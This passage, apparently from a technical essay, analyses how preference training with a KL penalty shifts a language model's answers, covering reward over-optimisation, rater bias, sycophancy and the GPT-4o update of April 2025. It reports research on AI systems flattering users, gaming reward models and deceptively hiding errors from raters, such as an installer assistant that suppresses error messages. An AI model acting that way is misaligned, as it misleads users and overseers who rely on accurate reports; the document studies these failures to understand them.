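The bracket stays positive until $s$ has risen by $\Delta r/\beta$, which is the full approval term. For the supplement, with a base probability of 0.20 and a full approval term of 2, stopping halfway through that rise gives log-odds of −0.39 and a "yes" probability of 0.40. Stopping early can also substitute for a penalty. Without a penalty the log-odds would keep rising, but stopping once they have risen by 2 gives the same "yes" probability, 0.65, as a finished run with β = 0.5.

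In the ideal result, equal reward gaps shift all log-odds equally. In an unfinished run, the speed of the shift also depends on the factor $p(1-p)$, so the log-odds of an answer that starts at 0.001 initially move about 160 times more slowly than those of one that starts at 0.20. Early stopping may therefore protect firmly held claims better than the formula implies, although in a real network all the answers share the same weights, so they don't move independently.

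Experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2022 suggest that the explicit KL penalty matters less than one might expect. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. At a given distance from the starting model, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the small reward model but no higher on the gold one. Developers don't always fix β in advance. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target distance and had a controller raise or lower β by up to 2 per cent at each update. For such a run, one needs the final β to convert an approval term into a reward gap.

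*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides some evidence that real runs miss the ideal result. It compares two ways of loosening the penalty. One periodically replaces the reference model, the model the penalty measures distance from, with the current tuned model. The other keeps the original reference and divides β by 2, then 3, and so on. Both would produce the same model if every stage reached its ideal result, but the runs that replaced the reference did better, possibly because they stayed near responses the reward model could score reliably.

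### Penalties that do something else

The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. Nobody can sum a KL divergence over every possible text, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still push the weights in the wrong direction. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, puts the estimate where it has this effect. Dymetman's description of GRPO as optimising exactly the penalised objective is true of the formula but not of the usual code. When the simplest estimator is used in the same place, its average effect on the weights is zero, whatever the value of β. Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and the versions with the correct gradient did better on mathematics and on science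 questions outside the training data.

Even with a correct penalty, training may not keep the base model's proportions if the network can't represent the ideal result. In an example from Dymetman, three of five possible answers are acceptable, and filtering the base model would give them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose the network can represent only two distributions. The first stays close to those proportions but produces an unacceptable answer 7 per cent of the time. The second does so only 2 per cent of the time, but produces the same acceptable answer 88 per cent of the time. When the penalty's weight, β, is below about 0.064, the second distribution scores higher on the penalised objective.

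*ARMOR* (2026) reports a related pattern in trained models. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures, but the divergence in the opposite direction fell much more slowly. This second divergence is large when the tuned model has dropped responses that the base model would give.

Collapse makes it harder to read credences from a model's answers. If raters like "yes" and "no" equally, the ideal result keeps the base model's odds. A collapsed model might instead give "yes" a probability near 0 or 1, which neither evidence nor approval would explain.

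### Errors in the reward model

Strong optimisation can go wrong even if training reaches the ideal result. Suppose a base model is equally likely to produce any of a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one nonsense sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. If a developer samples sentences and keeps those scoring above 99, about one in 10,000 of the kept sentences will be the nonsense. With exponential reweighting and β = 100, the best ordinary sentence becomes only 2.7 times as likely as the worst, but the nonsense becomes $e^{1000}$ times as likely as the worst, so the trained model would write almost nothing else.

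Researchers call this *reward over-optimisation*. Past some point, a higher score from the reward model goes with a worse result by the standard it was meant to represent. Gao and colleagues found that the score on that standard, the gold score, first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The over-optimised model may still be an exact conditional of the base model, but it is conditioned on a high score from a particular network, so the approval term includes that network's mistakes as well as what people like. Capping the rewards limits the damage from any one mistake.

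### Changing weights and filtering samples

Filtering selects among the base model's answers without changing its weights. Training changes the weights, so it might strengthen whatever in the model earns high ratings without strengthening whatever distinguishes true from false.

Suppose persuasiveness and accuracy have a correlation of 0.6 across the base model's answers, and raters reward only persuasiveness. The most persuasive of 1,000 answers will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in persuasiveness and, because of the correlation, about 1.9 above average in accuracy. A change in the weights could instead make every answer 3.2 standard deviations more persuasive without changing its accuracy.

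The KL penalty offers some protection. If accuracy and persuasiveness are both normally distributed, making answers more persuasive without making them more accurate produces a divergence of about 8. Raising accuracy by 1.9 at the same time produces a divergence of only about 5, because the answers still look like ones the base model might have written. The ideal result therefore keeps the correlation. Training risks losing it when the penalty is weak or missing, or when persuasiveness is much easier to change in the network than accuracy.

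Gao and colleagues' experiments show little sign of this danger. Reinforcement learning moved further from the starting model than filtering did to reach the same score from the small reward model, but both methods had similar gold scores at that point. Still, the gold model was another judge of quality, and an answer can get a high score from it without being true.

### Whether a conditional is worth having

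The derivation by Korbak and colleagues led alignment researchers to argue about whether developers should want a conditional of the base model at all. Some say that an assistant should give whichever answer looks best given its information, and that the best answer is not random. In their view, a developer who wants ten different poems should reward variety, because keeping the model close to web text is a poor way to get it. They regard the KL penalty as a practical aid that keeps a model trying new things and changes it slowly enough for the reward model to keep up. Their case is stronger for systems that run searches and act over many steps, because developers want those systems to make good decisions.

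Others doubt that people will ever give reliable feedback on whether a complicated answer is true. They would rather not trust the reward completely, and web text contains much human knowledge that a reward model lacks. Staying close to the data also seems principled if the aim is to predict the world well.

Which of these a developer wants matters for the thesis. A good decision-maker with a credence of 0.3 that the supplement works might say "probably not" every time. Its answer probabilities would then be 0 and 1, even though it was neither overconfident nor flattering anyone. So a shift in a model's answer probabilities towards 0 or 1 doesn't by itself show that approval has affected its credence.

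### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Much of current post-training doesn't depend on raters' tastes. Shah and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the dominant way to improve reasoning. A program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the answer key is right, the approved answer is also the true one, and the approval term moves the log-odds in the right direction. But most of what people ask has no answer key, including whether a new supplement will help a particular user's memory.

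Many developers have also dropped the KL penalty from this kind of training. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers that report better performance without it. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 41.5 per cent to 53.4 with the penalty and to 54.0 without it. The RLHF Book shows a healthy training run of OLMo 2, an open model, with β set to 0. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends the penalty for long runs that start after supervised fine-tuning. It periodically resets the reference model so that the penalty doesn't halt learning.

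When β is 0, the formula no longer gives a finite approval term, but the models don't drift without limit. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning tends towards the solutions of a new task that are closest to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does, and attributes this to training on the model's own current responses, not to the penalty. So a model trained without a penalty may stay fairly close to its base, but there is no known β from which to calculate how close.

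Developers also use AI models as judges. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares responses against written principles, and developers train the reward model on its choices. The algebra is the same, but the approval term then reflects how the AI judge interprets the principles, including any errors or biases.

Written principles can also influence a model without any reward. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic has trained models on stories of AIs behaving admirably, in a phase between pretraining and post-training. They describe Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, as partly an attempt to create a new type of character for post-training to draw out. Some of the developer's preferences may therefore already be in the model when reward training starts, and subtracting the approval term would not remove them.

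### What an approximate fit preserves

If "yes" scores higher than "no" on a question that occurs in training, every step in the two-answer model raises the odds of "yes" until training stops or the odds have shifted by the full approval term. The value of β and whether training finishes affect the size of the shift but not its direction. Poor penalties or collapse can also change the size. Someone with access to the models from before and after training can still measure the change in log-odds, but multiplying it by β may no longer give the reward gap.

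When answers have many wordings, even the direction of the change can be uncertain. In the earlier example, warm "yes" answers scored 2, curt ones scored 0, and every "no" scored 1. If every "no" scores 1.1 instead, "no" has the higher average. With β = 10 (light training), the ideal result makes "no" slightly more likely than before. With β = 0.5 (heavy training), the high score of the warm answers outweighs the low score of the curt ones, and "yes" gains 1.12 in log-odds. Light and heavy training could therefore change the probability of the same claim in opposite directions. But if every wording of one answer scores above every wording of the other, the formula gives the same direction for any β.

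The formula doesn't predict how a model's answers will change on questions that never came up in training. A model that has learned to reassure people about supplements may also reassure them about a mole or a tax return, depending on how the change in its weights generalises.

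## What a rater's approval is evidence of

Approval is evidence for a claim only if raters are more likely to approve of the claim when it is true than when it is false. A rater who approves of the claim that a memory supplement works may know the clinical trials, may be glad to hear it, or may be unable to check it. A given approval term shifts the log-odds equally in all these cases, so whether training moves a model towards the truth depends on why the raters approved.

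### True answers and welcome answers

Call an answer welcome if raters would like it to be true. Suppose that the four combinations of true or false and welcome or unwelcome are equally common before anyone rates them, and that raters approve of them at these invented rates:

| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| False | 0.7 | 0.1 |

These raters care about truth, since in each column they approve of more true answers than false ones. Among the answers they approve, the true share is

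$$\frac{0.9 + 0.5}{0.9 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.1} \approx 0.64,$$

up from 0.50. Someone who knows only that raters approved an answer should therefore become more confident that it is true. She should become even more confident that it is welcome, because the welcome share rises to 0.73.

A model answering a yes-or-no question has only two answers to choose from. If the supplement works, these are a welcome truth and an unwelcome falsehood, and approval raises the probability of the true answer from 0.50 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. If the supplement doesn't work, they are an unwelcome truth and a welcome falsehood, and the probability of the true answer falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.42. When the two cases are equally common, the model's average accuracy rises to 0.66, even though it falls on questions where people's hopes conflict with the facts.

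Heavier training makes the conflict worse. Lowering β is like requiring several independent judges to approve. With ten judges who approve at these rates, the model chooses the unwelcome truth over the welcome falsehood with probability 0.03. The welcome truth becomes almost certain to win, but its probability was already 0.90, so it gains little. Average accuracy drops to 0.52 because the model now gives the welcome answer to nearly every question.

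Approval also links truth and welcomeness, which were unrelated before. Among the approved answers in the table, 83 per cent of the unwelcome ones are true (0.5 out of 0.6), but only 56 per cent of the welcome ones are (0.9 out of 1.6). A welcome answer can win approval on its appeal alone, but an unwelcome one rarely wins approval unless it is true. This is an example of Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated qualities become negatively related within a group selected for having either one.

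The same thing happens when a model picks one of two answers in proportion to these approval rates. Its unwelcome answers are true 81 per cent of the time and its welcome ones 61 per cent. With ten judges, almost every unwelcome answer is true, while a welcome one is true 51 per cent of the time and so gives the user almost no information. On these assumptions, a user who hopes the supplement works should trust a discouraging answer more than an encouraging one.

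### What raters know and what they think they are judging

All these figures depend on raters being partly able to tell true answers from false ones. If raters approved of 80 per cent of welcome answers and 30 per cent of unwelcome ones, whether true or false, the probability of the unwelcome truth against the welcome falsehood would fall to 0.27. If raters know the subject, they might approve of 90 per cent of unwelcome truths and only 15 per cent of welcome falsehoods, perhaps because they still enjoy good news a little. The probability of the unwelcome truth then rises to 0.86, and heavier training raises it further.

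When raters recognise the truth and let it decide their rating, as the pharmacologists do in the sellers' pages example, the tuned model's probability can be a better guide to whether a claim is true than the base model's. This holds even if the raters also have preferences about what the truth should be. It is the best reply to the worry that preference training mixes what a model holds true with what raters want to hear, and some evidence supports it, such as InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA.

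How often raters do this is hard to establish. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rating measures a genuine preference when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views about it are stable, and the rating task doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. Contested questions of value often don't, and people may make up a preference on the spot when rating answers to them.

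Even a careful, consistent rater may answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. The second rater's approval is strong evidence that she welcomed a response, but poor evidence that the response is true. Asking her again wouldn't help, because she would give the same rating.

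### From the raters' leaning to the model's

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia trace how a leaning among raters reaches the tuned model. Consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if the answer $y$ endorses that belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be the weight that training gives the answer. (In the paper, β is the inverse of the β used here, so a large β there means heavy training.) The ideal tuned model endorses the belief with probability

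$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w]}.$$

Subtracting the base model's own rate of endorsement gives the covariance theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, w)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w].$$

Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when, among the base model's answers, endorsement goes together with high weight. If $p$ is the base model's probability of endorsing the belief, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of endorsing and correcting answers, the right-hand side becomes

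$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

For the supplement, with a base probability of 0.20, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the probability rises by 0.16 × 6.39 / 2.28 ≈ 0.45, from 0.20 to 0.65.

When training is light, $w$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the direction of the change depends on the sign of the *mean reward gap*, which is the average reward of endorsing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. Heavy training can reverse that direction, as it did in the example of the warm and curt answers.

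The mean reward gap comes from the raters. Their bias can be measured as the average log-odds that they prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one, with each pair of answers weighted by how often the base model would produce it. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, this bias equals the mean reward gap. If they fit it badly, the two can have opposite signs, but Shapira and colleagues prove that a bias large enough to outweigh the error of fit still produces a gap in favour of agreement.

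Light training can make a model less sycophantic even when raters prefer endorsing answers to corrections in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the rest are so fawning that they win once in a thousand. Raters then prefer endorsement in 54 per cent of comparisons, but the average log-odds of endorsement winning are −0.33, so light training reduces sycophancy.

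Raters might prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief because they share it, or because agreement seems kinder even when they don't. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is the most likely to hold the belief. If many raters share a misconception, their approval of answers that repeat it is mostly evidence that the misconception is common.

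### What reward models and raters favour

To see how often agreement earns more reward, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken guess or a challenge from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting the mistake. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the answers.

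Agreement had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the share was similar for the small and large reward models. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, which fits the view that approval usually favours the truth, but a user cannot know whether her own question is one of those prompts.

The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, to test whether the sign of the gap predicts behaviour. A larger N made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic where corrections had scored higher. The gaps came from a different model's answers, so the result isn't an artefact of reusing the same sample.

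The meaning of the gap is less certain. Instructions to support the user may also produce warmer or more confident writing, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the reward may be for tone. This makes little difference to predictions about the tuned model, because rewarding tone can also shift its answers, but it weakens the evidence that raters want agreement.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had earlier looked for a bias towards agreement in raters' own choices. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, then used the labels to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness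 also made a response more likely to be preferred. When they optimised responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, however, so a preference for agreement may partly be a preference for truth. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in three large datasets of human comparisons. An AI grader labelled users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored how far each response agreed with them. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

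| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. For valid factual claims, the preference is desirable. The results for invalid claims are more troubling, but only in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers in the role of users, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. People may be more lenient towards their own mistakes, which could explain the contrast, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test that.

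These results count against the idea that models learn to flatter because people reward flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that raters could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded. If raters approve an answer only when it is true, and users are right four times in five, a reward model that can't check the facts could predict 80 per cent of the approvals from agreement with the user alone. If it relies on that shortcut, it will also reward agreement when the user is wrong, where the raters would have withheld approval.

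AI judges can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an AI judge whose grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

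### Random errors and shared leanings

Raters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with what they want to hear. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked, and participants missed 91 per cent of the swaps. One participant preferred a sound answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the inaccurate alternative as specific and accurate.

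Random errors mostly weaken the signal. Suppose careful raters would prefer a correction to an endorsement 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If one label in five flips at random, the figure drops to 64 per cent and the gap to about 0.57, but the correction still gets the higher reward. Wu deliberately flipped labels and found that the average reward margin halved only after between a sixth and a third of them were flipped. As the labels got worse, though, the reward model's scores depended more on the length of a response, so a weak signal about quality can give superficial features more influence.

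A bias that raters share is harder to remove than independent errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction. They have not yet tested this, but their statistical point holds for any shared bias, including a taste for hopeful answers. Independent errors centred on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but more labels from raters with the same bias only measure that bias more precisely.

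### Removing the reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Whenever the user's belief is false, subtract from the reward of every endorsing answer the amount

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

This is the approval term in favour of endorsement, converted into units of reward. In the supplement example, λ is 1, which cancels the reward gap and returns the probability of "yes" to 0.20. If corrections already have the advantage, λ is 0 and nothing changes.

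This correction gives the model closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary result of training among those that endorse the false belief no more often than the base model does. It doesn't change the rest of the reward. In the example where warm "yes" answers scored better than curt ones, λ would be about 0.66, and the model would still learn to prefer the warm wording whenever it said "yes".

Shapira and colleagues derived the correction but did not test it end to end. To use it, a developer needs a reliable detector of agreement. This is hard to build because people often imply their views instead of stating them, and training may favor responses that the detector misclassifies. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, and the raters' approval did not supply that knowledge.

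### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater who values truth above everything can still approve of a falsehood if they can't see the evidence against it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an AI assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. If the rater takes a log without errors as a good sign, the assistant earns more approval by hiding a failed installation than by leaving the error visible.

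In the general model, each course of action has a true value $J$ and an apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is what the rater would expect from the part she sees. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary reward training favours whatever has the highest apparent value. The two values differ by the rater's average overestimate $E^+$ and underestimate $E^-$:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Suppose the behaviour that looks best to the rater looks better than the behaviour that is best, but is worse. Then $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher for the behaviour that looks best, so the rater overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first possibility *deceptive inflation*. They call the second *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value to make its work look as good as it is. They prove that training must produce at least one of the two, provided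 that what happened determines what the rater sees.

In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, compares the two to a child told to clean the house. The child can sweep the dirt under the sofa, or he can keep carrying the broom past the television so his parents notice him working. Emmons stresses that the definitions don't depend on what the system knows or intends. Trial and error is enough to produce concealment if concealment happens to earn more approval. Likewise, a model needs no view about the rater to cite a trial that doesn't support its answer about the supplement, or to bury a simple "no" under references nobody wanted.

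If raters see everything and choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, their comparisons determine the true values up to a constant. When raters see only part of what happened, one might try to correct for what they believed. This correction led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations by Lang and colleagues. It can fail even with unlimited data, because two different events may produce the same log, and the comparisons then determine only the average value the rater attaches to those events.

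In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) make the idea less demanding by describing a rater's belief as a list of features she thinks are present. In a well-known early case, raters watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. Someone who knew what the raters believed could treat their approval as evidence that grasping is good, without rewarding the hand's actual position. Lang and Forré prove that this recovers the raters' values if the features the raters believe they see vary enough to cover every combination that could occur. They suggest using large AI models to represent these beliefs but have not tried it. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods require someone to specify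 the beliefs by hand, which doesn't suit open-ended text.

The evidence that preference training misleads people is disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge answers to hard reading questions and programming tasks. After preference training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on the reading questions and 18.3 per cent on the programming tasks. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, the effect did not appear. They describe their own evidence as partial, so the question is still open, but the original percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect.

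### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval can also come from users, who have more at stake in the answer than a hired rater and are often less able to check it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model at the time, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

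The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The explanation is consistent with how the approval term enters the total reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal favours a correction by 0.5 and users' ratings favour agreement by 1. If users' ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward, the correction still leads by 0.2. At 40 per cent, agreement leads by 0.1, so training starts to favour agreement although nobody's opinion has changed. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and gave no measure of how much each change had contributed.

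Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, its other evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released it largely because of that trial. But a model that has learned to please users should get good ratings from them, so their approval could not show whether its answers had become less accurate.

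## Why conditioning on success can change conclusions about the world

If a patient tries a treatment and then says she is pleased, her approval is evidence that it worked. In preference training, the formula for the ideal result describes the texts one would expect if people approved of them, but developers aim for that result because they want approval, not because anyone has already given it. Control as inference, the approach to which Korbak and colleagues' derivation belongs, similarly chooses actions of every kind by assuming success. A known defect of this approach is that assuming success also changes the probabilities of events the decision-maker doesn't control.

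### Inferring actions from their success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, considers a decision-maker that moves from state to state by choosing actions. A world model gives the probability of each next state, and every step brings a reward. Levine adds a variable that means "this step went well" and sets

$$P(\text{went well} \mid \text{state}, \text{action}) = e^{\text{reward}},$$

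again with rewards that are never positive. One then supposes that every step went well and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions the decision-maker probably took. The probability of a whole history, given success, is proportional to its probability under the world model multiplied by the exponential of its total reward.

When every action has a certain result, this works as one would hope, and the history with the highest reward is the most probable. The trouble starts when chance plays a part. If $V$ is the value of whatever state comes next, exact conditioning adds to an action's immediate reward not the average of $V$ but

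$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{V}\right],$$

which depends mostly on the best outcomes. (The same kind of average favoured responses of uncertain quality when the reward itself was in doubt.)

Suppose a gamble pays 0 or −10 with equal chance, and a safe option pays −2. The gamble's expected value is −5, so the safe option is better on average. Exact conditioning values the gamble at

$$\log\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-10}\right) \approx -0.69,$$

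and so prefers it. If the two options were equally likely beforehand, the gamble has a probability of 0.79 after conditioning on success.

The probability of losing changes too. Given that the decision-maker gambled and that things went well, the chance that the gamble returned −10 is $e^{-10}/(1+e^{-10})$, or about 1 in 22,000, even though the gamble itself still loses half the time.

Levine explains the error as an assumption that the decision-maker can influence chance events, with a penalty that grows as their probabilities move away from the true ones. A coin that always lands the right way up has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from a fair coin. The gamble would then give a reward of 0, and subtracting the penalty leaves −0.69.

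Dividing the rewards by a large β, as in light preference training, weakens the effect. With β = 10, the gamble is worth about −3.8 on the original scale, so the safe option is again worth more. As β approaches zero, the gamble's value approaches that of its best outcome, even if the chance of winning is one in a million.

### Holding the world fixed

Levine's repair keeps the world model fixed and changes only the policy, the rule for choosing actions. It selects the policy whose histories are closest, in KL divergence, to the histories conditioned on success. An action's value is then its reward plus the ordinary average of $V$, so the gamble is worth −5 again and its probability falls to about 0.05. The repair assumes that the decision-maker can control the world only through its actions, as Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) state in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control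 as Inference*.

Following the exactly conditioned policy would give an average reward of about −4.4, compared with about −2.1 for the repaired policy.

Preference training with a KL penalty uses the repaired objective. It averages the reward over the ways the facts could turn out and penalizes only changes in the model's own text. Levine was writing about control problems, so applying his distinction to language models is an extrapolation, but the two objectives match term by term. In theory, then, reward training should not raise the probability a model assigns to the coin being loaded.

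### Imitating successful attempts

Developers can also train a model to imitate only the actions in successful attempts, as when they fine-tune a language model on its own highly rated answers. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that these attempts succeeded partly through good choices and partly through luck in the environment, which an imitator can't recreate. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, and that when the method fails, it fails by barely changing the policy.

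The guarantee applies to success as the developer defines it. Russo's faithful way of turning rewards into successes rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and treats the result as a probability of success. In the gamble example, −10 becomes 0, −2 becomes 0.8 and 0 becomes 1. The gamble then succeeds half the time and the safe option 80 per cent of the time, so imitating successes lowers the gamble's share of choices from 0.50 to 0.38. If the developer instead counts only rewards above −1 as successes, every success comes from the gamble, so the imitator always gambles, which researchers call "counting on luck".

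Even with the faithful definition, every gamble in the successful attempts wins. The imitator still makes good choices because it copies only the actions. But someone who treated these attempts as a fair sample of how gambles turn out would conclude that gambles always win.

Selecting for success can also distort predictions of the decision-maker's own later moves. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game of three rounds in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among random players who win, two-thirds started with a heart, because most of those who started with a diamond later picked a heart and lost. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, although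 it would always follow a first diamond with two more and win. Training it again on its own wins lowers that share to a half, and repeating this lowers it to a third.

Russo notes that text generation has no lucky draws, since each token is added to the ones before it. This is true if an answer's success depends only on the text. If approval also depends on a fact that the text doesn't determine, such as whether a treatment works, then that fact has the same role as luck.

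### A treatment that may not work

Let an adviser have a credence of 0.3 that a treatment works. A patient who tries it will approve of the advice with probability 0.8 if the treatment works and 0.2 if it doesn't. Conditioning on her approval gives

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63.$$

This credence is right for someone who learns that the patient did approve, but not for an adviser who is still deciding what to say, because wanting approval gives her no evidence about the treatment.

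Now suppose we hold the fact fixed and condition only the adviser's choice of sentence on approval. The adviser would otherwise choose evenly between an encouraging sentence and a cautious one, and the patient is one and a half times as likely to approve after the encouraging one, whatever the treatment does to her. (The 0.8 and 0.2 are then averages over the two sentences.) Conditioning raises the probability of the encouraging sentence from 50 to 60 per cent but leaves the adviser's credence at 0.3.

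The two advisers may tell the patient the same thing but would act differently themselves. Suppose the treatment is worth taking only if it is more likely than not to work. An adviser who gives it a 0.63 probability of working would take it herself and stop looking for alternatives, while one who gives it 0.3 would do neither. The first adviser is doing something like wishful thinking, and the second is giving a slanted report.

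### Desires that work like evidence

The comparison with wishful thinking is quite exact. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, proposes an economic model in which a person's belief in a state of the world $s$ is

$$\pi(s) \propto p(s)\, e^{\psi f(s)}.$$

Here $p(s)$ is what she would believe if she had no stake in the outcome, $f(s)$ is her payoff in that state, and ψ measures her optimism. Mayraz observes that this is Bayes' rule with the payoff in place of evidence, as if the optimist thought nature had arranged the world for her benefit. If a working treatment is worth 1 to her and a useless one 0, a ψ of 1.39 raises her probability that the treatment works from 0.3 to 0.63. One of his examples is a 1968 study by Knox and Inkster, in which racetrack bettors became more confident in a horse after betting on it.

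Caplin and Leahy's *Wishful Thinking* (2016) derives a similar formula by having agents trade off the pleasure of hopeful expectations against a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for departing from what the evidence supports. In the simplest case, the best compromise multiplies the objective probability of each state by $e^{\theta u}$, where $u$ is the utility of that state and θ measures how easily the agent can fool herself. Preference training has the same objective, with β in place of $1/\theta$, but it reweights texts instead of states of the world. The algebra alone therefore can't settle whether reward training resembles wishful thinking or a slanted report, because that depends on what the probabilities are about.

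Caplin and Leahy's agents misread the evidence in a welcome direction and then reason correctly from it, rather than simply adopting a welcome conclusion. Caplin and Leahy cite an experiment on parents who all said that home care was better for children than day care. Parents whose children were in day care rated a fictional study supporting day care above one supporting home care, and parents who cared for their children at home did the opposite. An outsider who saw only the parents' summaries of the studies would have trouble detecting the bias, because each summary supports the conclusion drawn from it.

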